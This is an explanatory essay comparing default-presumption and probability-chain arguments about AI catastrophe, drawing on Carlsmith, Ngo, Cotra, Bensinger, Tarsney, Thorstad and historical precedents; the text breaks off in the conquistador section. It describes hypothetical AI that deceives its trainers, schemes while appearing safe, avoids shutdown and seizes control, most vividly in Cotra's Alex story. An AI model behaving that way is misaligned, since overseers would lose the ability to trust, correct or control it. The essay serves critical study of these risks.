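# Default presumptions and probability chains in arguments about AI catastrophe

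## What are the two ways of arguing that AI could be catastrophic?

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human or permanently take away humanity's power to decide its own future. The term "AI catastrophe" covers both outcomes. In 2023, prominent AI scientists signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, on the importance of reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, has said he worries about losing control over beings more intelligent than humans. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists both in its review of earlier writing. Others reject the idea outright, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers it unfounded speculation. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his reasoning premise by premise.

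No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind, so nobody can estimate the probability from past cases. People have to rely on arguments instead, and they mostly argue in two ways.

Companies may build AI systems far more capable than people, and people may then lose control of them. One way to argue for this concern is that much more capable agents tend to end up in charge, so people should expect these systems to end up in charge unless something specific prevents it. The other is to break the concern into steps. Companies would have to become able to build such systems, decide to build them, fail to give them acceptable goals, and then fail to stop them once they misbehaved. Someone who argues this way estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities together.

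The first version rests on a default presumption, and the second on a probability chain. A default presumption is a conclusion that stands unless someone gives a specific reason against it. Here that reason would be a safeguard that stops more capable AI from dominating, such as a technical barrier, a ban, good goals in the AI systems, or effective oversight.

### The second species

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) gives a well-known argument of the first kind. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do well across a wide range of intellectual tasks.) Humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually be better than humans at the tasks that keep humans in control. If those AIs do not want to obey, humanity might become only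 the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future.

Ngo calls this the "second species" argument. In the version he defends, there is a significant chance of this outcome "without a concerted effort to prevent it". That qualifier makes the argument a default presumption, meaning a claim about what happens if nobody intervenes. It leaves open that an intervention might work. Ngo gives no percentage or date, and he doesn't claim that the outcome is nearly certain, though a bolder author could use the same form of argument to claim that.

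An argument from a default can support a conclusion about risk without assigning a probability to every step. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives one such argument. If agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, developers will find it hard to be very confident, before they first deploy a new agent, that training has removed the tendency. If the harm from power-seeking would be catastrophic, that lack of confidence is enough to make deployment dangerous.

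This form of argument can be very short. In a January 2024 essay, the first in his series on "otherness and control", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the second-species argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and one conclusion, "That's scary." He admits that this is very far from airtight logic, but he still uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

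### One report, both forms

Carlsmith also wrote one of the best-known arguments of the second kind. His report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy presents both kinds side by side, which makes them easy to compare.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, starts with what he calls a backdrop picture, in which intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for controlling and transforming the world, so building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". He concludes that people should approach the choice with extreme caution, and notes that the same would hold for new biological agents. He gives no probability at this stage, and someone could accept the whole picture and still put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or at 90%.

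The rest of the report tries to narrow that down by breaking one version of the worry into six premises, which run from the feasibility of building the relevant systems by 2070 to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He says that he mainly hopes to lay out the arguments in a way that helps people debate them, and that the particular number matters less. A chain does help with this, because people who disagree about "playing with fire" may have trouble saying what they disagree about, and they can find out by comparing their numbers for each premise.

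The conclusion of the shorter version that Carlsmith announced in March 2023 again uses both ways of arguing. It first describes humanity as trying to build something akin to a second advanced species and then, after the words "more specifically", goes through the steps.

Ngo also uses a chain, though he puts no numbers in it. His argument has four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; their goals will conflict with human ones; and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, he ranks his confidence in these claims, assuming for each that the earlier ones are true. He is most confident in the first, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second. One author can therefore use both forms, a presumption to explain why the subject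 deserves attention and a chain to work out how worried to be. The difficulty comes when the two seem to support different degrees of worry.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A probability chain depends on one piece of mathematics. The conditional probability of B given A is how likely B is in the cases where A happens. In symbols, provided that A has some chance of happening:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

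Suppose that it snows on 20% of winter nights in some town. After a snowy night the morning train runs late half the time. When it has snowed and the train is late, a commuter misses her nine o'clock meeting 60% of the time. How often do all three things happen? Out of 100 winter mornings, 20 follow snow. On 10 of those the train is late, and on 6 of those 10 she misses the meeting. The answer is 6%, and the general rule behind it is the chain rule:

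P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Here the product is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06. A longer chain works the same way, with each new factor conditional on everything before it.

Multiplying like this is valid even when the steps are not independent, though people sometimes object that it assumes they are. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Snow and late trains are not independent, but the rule accounts for this because the second factor is the chance of a late train *after snow*.

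The objection does apply to someone who leaves out the conditions. Suppose the train is late on only 5% of mornings without snow. Out of every 100 winter mornings, it is then late on 10 snowy ones and 4 others, or 14% in total. Multiplying 20% by 14% gives a 2.8% chance of snow and a late train, when the true figure is 10%. The same mistake can also make a combination look too likely. A quarter of the cards in a full deck are hearts, and multiplying 25% by itself three times gives about 1.6%. The real chance of being dealt three hearts in a row is about 1.3%, because each heart that leaves the deck makes the next one slightly less likely.

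In an argument about AI, the probability of a late step assumes that the earlier steps are true. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns AI systems that seek power in ways that do enormous damage. Its probability in the chain is for a world where companies can build such systems, have strong incentives to do so, and find safe versions much harder to make than unsafe ones. That world is already in trouble, and a reader who estimates the probability for the world as it looks today will give the wrong number. The chain rule is a theorem, so errors can only come from the list of steps or the probabilities people assign to them.

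### Conjunction and disjunction

A conjunction, such as "it snows, the train is late *and* the commuter misses her meeting", is true only if all of its parts are true, so it can never be more probable than its least probable part. A disjunction is true if at least one of its parts is true, so it can never be less probable than its most probable part. If the commuter can miss the meeting because of the snow and the late train *or* because she overslept, the chance of oversleeping adds to the probability that she misses it, but mornings when both happen count only once.

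*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's topic guide, gives an AI example of each kind of model. Carlsmith's model is conjunctive because all six of its conditions must hold for catastrophe to occur. The disjunctive example comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that any one of several conditions could cause catastrophe. According to the entry, both models are simplifications, since a real disaster might follow from two conditions together or from a third alone.

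*AI doom is not only disjunctive* proposes treating the risk from any single AGI project as a conjunction, and so as fairly unlikely, but the risk from all projects over time as a disjunction. As an invented example, if each project had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the projects were independent, the chance that at least one of thirty would cause one is about 45%. Real projects share methods, staff and regulations, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the total risk would probably be lower than 45%, though it could still be well above 2%.

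A conjunction becomes a disjunction when one asks about the opposite outcome. The snow keeps the commuter from her meeting only if three things go wrong, so it won't stop her if any one of them goes right. The same is true of a default presumption. Taken literally, "AI will dominate unless some safeguard works" means that AI will dominate if every safeguard fails, and "every safeguard fails" is a conjunction. So the word "and" can't be the whole difference between the two forms. They differ more in their starting point and in which outcome needs explaining.

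### Which catastrophe, and by when?

Writers in this field count extinction as only one of several catastrophic outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints and analyses extinction separately. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* is about the narrowest outcome, the death of everyone, but its review of earlier work also describes "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control of the politics, economy and culture they depend on. Humanity could permanently lose power this way even if nobody died. The wider category includes extinction, which would also end humanity's power over its future, so a person can consistently put extinction at 2% and AI catastrophe in the wider sense at 10%.

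Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe differently, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilization could realistically reach. (In a March 2022 talk he used a starker wording, an event that could destroy the entire future.) Losing power to AI would not necessarily meet this definition, because a future controlled by AI systems might conceivably be good. He therefore needs his sixth premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Anyone who considers the permanent loss of power catastrophic in itself does not need this premise.

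Estimates also differ in which causes they include. Carlsmith's estimate excludes cases where AI gives the wrong people too much power. Ngo also excludes the use of AI to develop weapons, and harmful changes to the structure of society, such as more concentrated economic power. An estimate of the risk from every kind of AI catastrophe would have to include these causes.

Estimates also depend on the time span they cover. With a steady risk of 0.2% a year, the chance of catastrophe would be about 2% over ten years and nearly 10% over fifty, so two forecasters who agree completely could give those two different figures. Some estimates are also conditional on somebody building very advanced AI, and these should be higher than estimates that allow for the possibility that nobody does.

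Even one author's figures can be hard to compare. In May 2022 Carlsmith put the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%. In the conclusion of the shorter version, he also wrote "greater than 10%", but for the chance that he would live to see AI systems permanently disempower humanity. The second figure has a different deadline and leaves out the last premise, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Percentages from different authors need at least as much care, since authors rarely coordinate their definitions.

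### Where the two forms come apart

An argument of either form is only as strong as its support, whether that is the reasons for the default presumption or the steps and probabilities in the chain. Even when that support is good, the two forms can lead the same person to different conclusions.

One issue is who has the burden of proof. If danger is presumed, optimists have to name a safeguard that will work, whereas Andreessen holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, which puts the burden on the people who are worried. Another issue is whether routes to disaster that nobody has thought of should raise the estimate, and whether safeguards that nobody has thought of should lower it. A determined sceptic might also be able to make almost any outcome look improbable by splitting it into more and more steps. Does arguing from a presumption have the same weakness, or the reverse?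 Finally, people now have years of experience with language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text. How much should the behaviour of these systems change the view of someone who began with a presumption, and which numbers should it change for someone who began with a chain of probabilities?

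## How does a default-presumption argument work?

A default presumption starts from a rule that has exceptions. For AI, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Agents that are much more capable than others tend to end up in control of them.
2. Future AI systems will be agents much more capable than humans.
3. Nobody has found a safeguard that would stop these systems from taking control.
4. So people should expect AI to take control, until someone finds such a safeguard.

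AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page about existential risk ("x-risk"), gives a stricter version of the argument. It says that humans *will* lose control of the future if a "species" more cognitively capable than humans appears, and that AI will be that species. This version leaves no room for safeguards, so one case of a more capable party failing to take over would refute it. A version that says "tend to" instead of "will" survives such cases, but anyone who relies on it has to check whether AI is an exception.

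The argument also has to use "capable" in the same sense in both premises. AI Impacts lists the objection that a calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but does not dominate anyone. Someone making the argument therefore needs to name the abilities that bring control, perhaps planning and persuasion, and explain why AI will have those abilities in particular.

### Reasoning with exceptions

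People who know that Tweety is a bird conclude that it flies if they know nothing that rules this out. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they drop the conclusion, though it was reasonable to draw it before. Philosophers call this defeasible reasoning, and they call the fact that Tweety is a penguin a defeater. If all birds flew, Tweety's being a bird would guarantee that it flies, whatever else turned out to be true. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter set out rules for the looser, defeasible kind of inference in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980).

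The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If a wall looks red and a visitor then notices a red lamp shining on it, the wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. Evidence that a safeguard works would rebut the presumption about AI. Showing that capable agents dominate only when they compete for food would undercut it, because this would remove one reason to fear AI without giving any reason to think it safe.

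The penguin example also shows that a narrow generalisation takes precedence over a broad one. What people know about penguins overrides what they know about birds in general. Similarly, solid knowledge of how AI systems trained on human writing behave should override a rule about capable agents in general.

In *On Presumption* (1983), Edna Ullmann-Margalit argues that people often have to act before they know the facts, and a presumption settles how to proceed. A presumption can be justified because it is usually right, or because wrongly rejecting it would be much worse than wrongly following it. Courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and they would do so even if most defendants were guilty.

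Both justifications can apply to AI, but they support different conclusions. If wrongly trusting a powerful system could be fatal and wrongly distrusting it would cause a year's delay, developers should treat it as dangerous until they have good evidence that it isn't. This difference in stakes justifies caution, but it doesn't show that the system probably is dangerous. That claim requires evidence about how such systems usually turn out.

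The search for safeguards can also mislead people. Failing to find something is evidence of its absence only if the search would probably have found it. A birdwatcher who sees no penguins in thick fog has learned very little about whether any are there. Researchers are looking for ways to control systems that don't exist yet, so they can't test most of their ideas on those systems. The lack of a proven safeguard matters a great deal to a company about to deploy such a system, but it is weaker evidence about what researchers will have found ten years from now.

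### Three meanings of "default"

"By default" can refer to what happens in most cases, what happens if nobody intervenes, or what people should assume until somebody gives them a reason not to. These three can differ, as they do with appendicitis. Most patients with access to a hospital survive because surgeons remove the appendix, but the disease often kills if nobody treats it. A doctor may assume that a sharp pain in the lower right abdomen is appendicitis until a scan shows otherwise, even if many patients with that pain have something else.

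In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI, disaster is likely "by default (in the absence of specific countermeasures)". Without the explanation in parentheses, readers can easily interpret "by default" in different ways. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes a more optimistic writer's remark that alignment, meaning AI that wants what people want it to want, seems reasonably likely even if "we get misalignment by default". The remark makes sense if "by default" means without intervention, but contradicts itself if it means in most cases.

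An argument fails when its premise uses one meaning and its conclusion another. Suppose that AI would take over with 90% probability if companies took only basic precautions, and with 5% probability if they took serious ones. Takeover is then the default in the sense that it happens if nobody makes a special effort. But if there is an 80% chance that companies will take serious precautions, the overall probability is:

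0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

Someone who quotes the 90% as a forecast ignores the possibility that people will act to prevent a catastrophe. Sceptics can make the reverse mistake. If AI systems mostly behave well under today's precautions, that alone doesn't show how they would behave without them.

*P(doom|AGI) is high* (2023), whose title means the probability of doom given AGI, makes a different unsupported step, from a default presumption to a probability. It lists four unsolved problems, including getting an AI's goals right and preventing misuse. Since any one of them could bring disaster, the post concludes that "the default is doom", and its author puts the probability at about 90%. The unsolved problems are a good reason to assume that AGI would be unsafe until someone shows otherwise. But to justify 90%, one would also have to show that the problems will probably remain unsolved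 and that each of them, left unsolved, usually leads to disaster. One commenter objected that arguments like this mostly assume doom instead of arguing for it. The author replied that Carlsmith's report assumes "we're fine by default". Even if the author is right about Carlsmith, making the opposite assumption without support doesn't justify an estimate.

### Four versions of the presumption

Carlsmith's one-premise version, about "a second advanced species", lists no exceptions. It doesn't need any because its conclusion is only "That's scary." It is reasonable to fear a danger that people may well avert, so a plausible safeguard wouldn't refute the argument.

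Ajeya Cotra makes a much more definite claim in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She thinks that AI is more likely than not to take over if three assumptions hold. The first is that companies race to train the most powerful models they can. The second is that rewarding a model for good performance on many kinds of task, as judged partly by people, eventually produces AI that can advance science on its own. The third is that companies work on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

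She explains why with a story about a company called Magma and its model, Alex. Magma's staff reward Alex when its work looks good to them. Because they make mistakes, Alex can sometimes get more reward by misleading them than by being honest. Once Alex understands how its training works, it misleads them on purpose while always appearing safe. Later Magma sets many copies of Alex to work on research, and people lose track of what the copies are doing. Seizing control then becomes the best way for Alex to secure its rewards, or to achieve almost any other goal it might have. If people catch and punish an early attempt, they will probably just teach Alex to be more patient.

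Cotra says that she doesn't assume racing and weak precautions because she believes in them. She wants a clear picture of what would happen without special efforts, so that people can then discuss which efforts would help. Her "default" is therefore what happens if nobody intervenes, and her claim that takeover is more likely than not applies only to a world where her assumptions hold. (She does doubt that developers will hold back, since she expects somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race ahead.)

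Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fills in the step that Cotra leaves open. His argument in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) concerns "STEM-level" AGI, which has the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. Three of his premises begin "As a strong default, absent alignment breakthroughs". The first is that such systems won't value human survival for its own sake. The second is that systems which don't value it will want to kill everyone if they can. The third, which also makes an exception for breakthroughs in global coordination, is that developers will soon make the systems capable enough to kill everyone.

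So far this is a claim about what happens unless something changes. Bensinger then adds that breakthroughs of either kind are very unlikely to come in time, and concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans. This is a legitimate way to turn a conditional default into a forecast, because Bensinger states the extra premise the forecast needs and readers can dispute it.

Bensinger also demands more of a safeguard than Cotra does, since he would count only a breakthrough, not effort alone. If a company hires a large team to prevent a takeover and tests its models hard for signs of one, it no longer fits Cotra's assumption of weak precautions, so her conclusion doesn't apply to it, but Bensinger's still does. He separates the claim that careless developers will build dangerous systems from what he calls the "much stronger" claim that even the most safety-conscious developers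 will fail, as a strong default, if they build AI powerful enough to stop everyone else's dangerous AI.

The 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares states its thesis in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI far better than humans at almost every mental task, built with anything like today's methods. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* summarises the book as arguing that such methods would produce alien minds with preferences very unlike ours, and that these minds would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing their aims. The only exceptions left are not building superintelligence and building it by very different methods. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book relies on an analogy with evolution instead of evidence, and offers no theory that data could refute. This objection is stronger against the book's thesis than against Carlsmith's,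 because an analogy can be enough to support "that's scary", while "everyone dies" needs strong evidence that there are so few exceptions.

### Would most agents want power?

Past cases of domination might support the presumption. So might instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money, are useful for so many goals that most agents will pursue them. An AI with almost any goal would have some use for resources and a reason to avoid shutdown, since it couldn't pursue its goal once it was off.

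Christian Tarsney tries to make this precise in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about, including gambles that give each outcome some probability. He then asks what an agent would choose if its goals were random, meaning that the odds favour no outcome over any other, no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He assumes the agent always picks the option that gives it the best result on average.

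For example, a diner might choose between a restaurant that serves soup, curry, pizza and salad and one that serves only soup. Nobody knows which dish she likes best, and each of the four is equally likely. There is a 3/4 chance that her favourite isn't soup, in which case she picks the first restaurant. If it is soup, the restaurants are equally good for her and she tosses a coin. The chance that she picks the first restaurant is therefore 3/4 + 1/8, or 87.5%.

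If the soup restaurant is replaced with a canteen that hands out one of the four dishes at random, any diner who prefers some dishes to others will choose the full menu. Tarsney proves general versions of both results. If one position offers everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the other's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

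Real choices usually involve giving something up, however, and then the result can fail to hold. Suppose two canteens each offer four dishes. One lets diners veto a dish and serves them one of the other three at random. The other lets them name a favourite, which they get half the time, and otherwise serves one of the other three at random. Which canteen gives a diner more power over her lunch depends on her tastes. If she hates one dish and likes the rest equally, the veto guarantees her a good meal, while naming a favourite gets her one five times in six. If she likes only one dish, naming it gets her a good meal half the time, and the veto only a third of the time. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose, so a forecaster would need to know something about the agents' goals.

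The problem mostly goes away when an agent could gain near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could satisfy any preferences, so nearly every agent would be tempted by such power, unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt would require giving up too much. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to what future AI systems will do if they have a real chance of near-total control. It may be of little use for predicting their behavior if they live in a world where many parties share power and grabbing it is risky, as people do now.

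David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that arguments of this sort prove too little. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, power can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it. Pursuing some power is also very different from pursuing so much that humanity permanently loses its own. The argument about catastrophe requires the claim that agents would pursue that much, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

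Thorstad's main target is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an AI moves between possible states of the world and gets a reward in each. Shutdown is a single state that the AI can never leave. Most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour keeping options open over shutting down. Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states that the AI also can't leave, where it does things like count sheep. By the same reasoning, most AIs would now choose to enter Dreamland. If that is right, developers have an easy way to keep AIs harmless. If the AI would instead see that all those states are much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

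He also questions the shuffling of values. He would mildly like to help an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but he doesn't have his current values by mere luck. If blackmail and murder were added to the list of things he might do to her, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, yet he would be no more likely to become one.

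This last objection also bears on Tarsney's proofs, which represent complete ignorance of an agent's goals by treating every swap of values between outcomes as equally likely. Tarsney says he hasn't shown that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training to learn that disempowering humanity is wrong, which is compatible with Tarsney's mathematics. The open question is how well training will instil acceptable goals, and Tarsney considers it unclear whether that will be hard. His result about absolute power does partly answer Thorstad on how much power an AI would seek. According to that result, agents with very different goals would want total control if it were easy to obtain.

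### Counting the possible goals

Some people argue that training is much more likely to produce harmful goals than safe ones because far more of the possible goals are harmful. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general pattern. If a process draws from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, then, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys", the result will probably be an X. In the argument about AI, the space contains all possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival.

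In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger applies similar reasoning to plans. He considers choosing at random from all the plans that would succeed in creating a working computer copy of a human brain, with shorter plans more likely to be chosen. He expects nearly all of these plans to kill everyone if carried out, because a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes anyone who might interfere. He adds that current methods are on track to produce AI that resembles such a random plan more than the plans of brilliant humans in the ways that matter, though he grants in a note that neither is a particularly good approximation. His argument depends heavily on the comparison between AI and random plans, since people don't choose plans at random.

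In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute a related argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. The argument is that a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal and still behave well in training, whereas a non-schemer needs benign motives, so there seem to be many more possible schemers.

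The same reasoning would also wrongly imply that neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI, can't learn anything useful. Among all the networks that fit their training examples, those that give wrong answers to new questions vastly outnumber those that give right ones. By this reasoning, training should produce a network that has merely memorised its examples, a failure known as overfitting. In practice, trained networks routinely do well on new questions.

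What the count leaves out is how strongly training favours some goals over others. In symbols:

odds of a harmful goal = (number of harmful goals / number of safe goals) × (chance of landing on a given harmful goal / chance of landing on a given safe goal)

Suppose harmful goals outnumber safe ones by a million to one, but training is ten million times more likely to produce any particular safe goal than any particular harmful one. The odds are then ten to one in favour of a safe goal. The count also depends on how finely goals are divided. "Make paperclips" is one goal, or a thousand if each shade of paperclip counts as a separate goal.

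Defenders of the counting argument reply that engineers worked hard to prevent overfitting, and that nobody has comparable techniques against scheming. Someone who knew nothing of those techniques would have been right to expect overfitting. The reply is fair, but it turns the argument from a forecast into a claim about what happens if nobody intervenes. It also overstates the engineers' role, because large networks often do well on new questions even without the techniques meant to prevent overfitting.

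A more modest version of the argument does not assume that every goal is equally likely. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so people should take the possibility seriously unless someone explains why training would avoid it. This version is reasonable, but it supports only a vague level of concern.

The mistakes that AI systems have actually made suggest that training errors are less random than a draw from all possible goals. Thorstad describes an agent that had learned to open chests with keys but, when keys were plentiful, collected them and ignored the chests. Its goal was wrong but very close to the right one, and almost no random draw would have come so close. Examples like this show that training can produce the wrong goal, but we can't determine how harmful such a small error would be in a far more powerful system by counting possible goals.

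### Knowing the end without the route

A novice playing chess against a world champion can predict that he will lose, but not which moves the champion will make. If he could predict the moves, he could play that well himself. Yudkowsky has long used this comparison to answer people who ask exactly how an AI would defeat humanity.

Bensinger quotes an observer, Jack Rabuck, who applied the idea to an interview in which Dwarkesh Patel kept pressing Yudkowsky for predictions. According to Rabuck, Patel thinks of human extinction as the end of a long chain of events, so preventing any one of them would save everyone. Yudkowsky thinks that most routes lead to extinction, so he can be confident of that outcome without any special insight into what happens next year.

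The novice's prediction is safe because the players want opposite results, they start with equal forces, and the novice has agreed to play. These conditions may not hold for humans and AI. Humans would start with nearly all the world's resources, and even a chess champion might well lose to a decent club player if she started without her queen and rooks. Humans could also refuse to play by not building the AI. Finally, the chess analogy gives no reason to expect a conflict, so the argument needs a separate reason, such as instrumental convergence.

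The game also has to reward skill. A careful child can always draw at noughts and crosses against the best player in the world. Bensinger thinks science has plenty of room for superhuman skill, and points to the board game Go, where AI went within a year from being too weak to beat the worst human professionals to being unbeatable by the best. But a Go program can practise against itself millions of times, while many scientific experiments take months.

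One can doubt that chess is the right comparison, and Aryeh Englander raised a similar doubt about rockets in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Bensinger reproduces. Englander accepted that someone who doesn't understand rockets should expect theirs to explode. But he worried that building AI might not resemble building a rocket, and that allowing for this should lower the estimated risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky answered that if a flying machine faces basic obstacles, recruiting more optimists with different theories won't make it fly.

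That is true of the machine, but Englander was asking how confident an observer should be. An observer might be 70% sure that the chess comparison fits, and put the chance of an AI takeover at 95% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate should then be about 70%. She can still be very worried, but she can't be nearly certain of a takeover unless she is also nearly certain that the comparison fits.

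The route to superintelligence may matter as well. In a discussion of MIRI's essay *the problem*, one participant linked MIRI's talk of "default outcomes" to the difficulty of saying anything confident about the period between today's AI and superintelligence. Another argued that a takeover would be much harder to analyse if people had worked with near-human AI for three years before anything was obviously superintelligent. After attempting the analysis, this participant judged a takeover about three times less likely in that case.

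## Do past cases of domination support a presumption about AI?

The first premise of the default argument is that agents much more capable than others have tended to end up in control of them. People who make this claim usually have in mind that humans dominate the other apes and outlasted every other kind of human, and that small bands of Europeans conquered large empires in the sixteenth century. A reference class is a set of past cases that forecasters use to set a starting probability for a new one. These cases are a useful reference class for AI only if the same causes would be at work again.

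### Humans and the other apes

The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage. Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", in a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*.

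In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) reasons much as Ngo does in the second-species argument, but concludes only that people will face the problem of retaining power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves, not that they will fail to solve it. He defines "power" as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do.

Humans clearly have this kind of power over gorillas. Both species of gorilla are critically endangered, and their survival depends largely on what people do about hunting, logging and disease. It is less clear which human abilities led to this power. Campanella (2024), in *AI risk management navigating myths and realities*, credits much bigger brains. But *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on evolution and AI, says only that it has been the most dominant species for "at least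 several millennia". If dominance came that late, large brains alone can't have produced it.

Over those years, however, people had learned more from each other. *Limits to Learning* points out that when individuals copy each other's behaviour, what one of them has learned no longer dies with her. Over many generations, a group can build up skills that nobody could have invented alone.

Ngo makes the same point with an example. A single modern human dropped into the Stone Age would probably not take it over. She might know that antibiotics and engines are possible, but she couldn't make either without the mines, factories and specialists she had left behind. She would also be outnumbered and have to sleep. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo told Filan that people underrate this cultural side of human intelligence, which is spread across many individuals.

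The Stone Age example gives good reason to doubt that a single clever AI with no tools or helpers would take over the world, but weaker reason to doubt that many AIs could. Ngo also told Filan that copying a trained model takes very few resources, so whoever builds one AGI will probably end up with many. He imagines 10,000 of the best scientists thinking a thousand times faster than normal. They would have more trouble than ordinary scientists working with the physical world, but they could do centuries of thinking in a year.

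One party can dominate another without being better at everything. Russell notes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but this hasn't protected them. An AI's weakness at some tasks would therefore protect people only if those tasks mattered for keeping control.

Ability may not have been the only thing that mattered, either. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo writes that human success also came from a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". Evolution gave humans that drive along with their intelligence, so the ape case can't show what intelligence would do without it. An AI might acquire a similar drive through instrumental convergence, but that argument needs support that the comparison with gorillas can't provide.

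### Neanderthals

Modern humans also replaced other kinds of human, including the best known, the Neanderthals of Europe and western Asia. Modern humans spread across Europe from about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years. The Neanderthals did leave descendants, and most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry one or two per cent Neanderthal DNA.

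Bigger brains can't explain this outcome, because Neanderthal brains were about as large as those of modern humans. Some researchers think modern humans had better tools or planned further ahead, while others think they lived in larger groups with wider contacts. The Neanderthals may also have already been vulnerable, since their populations were small and inbred and the climate was changing sharply. Modern humans may have absorbed some of them through interbreeding.

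The success of modern humans supports the claim that greater intelligence leads to domination only if there is separate evidence, such as tools or art, that they were more intelligent. Inferring their intelligence from their success would make the argument circular. Archaeologists disagree about how large the difference in intelligence was.

Modern humans were living in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago, but Neanderthals lived in the same region tens of thousands of years later. Whatever advantage modern humans eventually had over Neanderthals, it didn't secure them the region the first time they lived there.

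### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, uses a different kind of precedent in *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Both sides in these conquests were human, so the gap in ability was far smaller than the gap between humans and gorillas.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by 1521 the Aztec capital had fallen. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men and went on to take much of Peru. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers and fought larger forces. He planned to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean so that nobody else could trade there. Kokotajlo considers this plan complete by 1513, although Afonso failed that year to capture Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea.

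In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says he wanted to refute the view that an AI would need godlike intelligence or technology to take over. An AI will probably start out in a laboratory with very little money and few resources, and some people infer that it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors were never that strong. They started small, and each victory brought them allies for the next battle.

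Historians and forum commenters have proposed several explanations for their success, and each has a different implication for AI.

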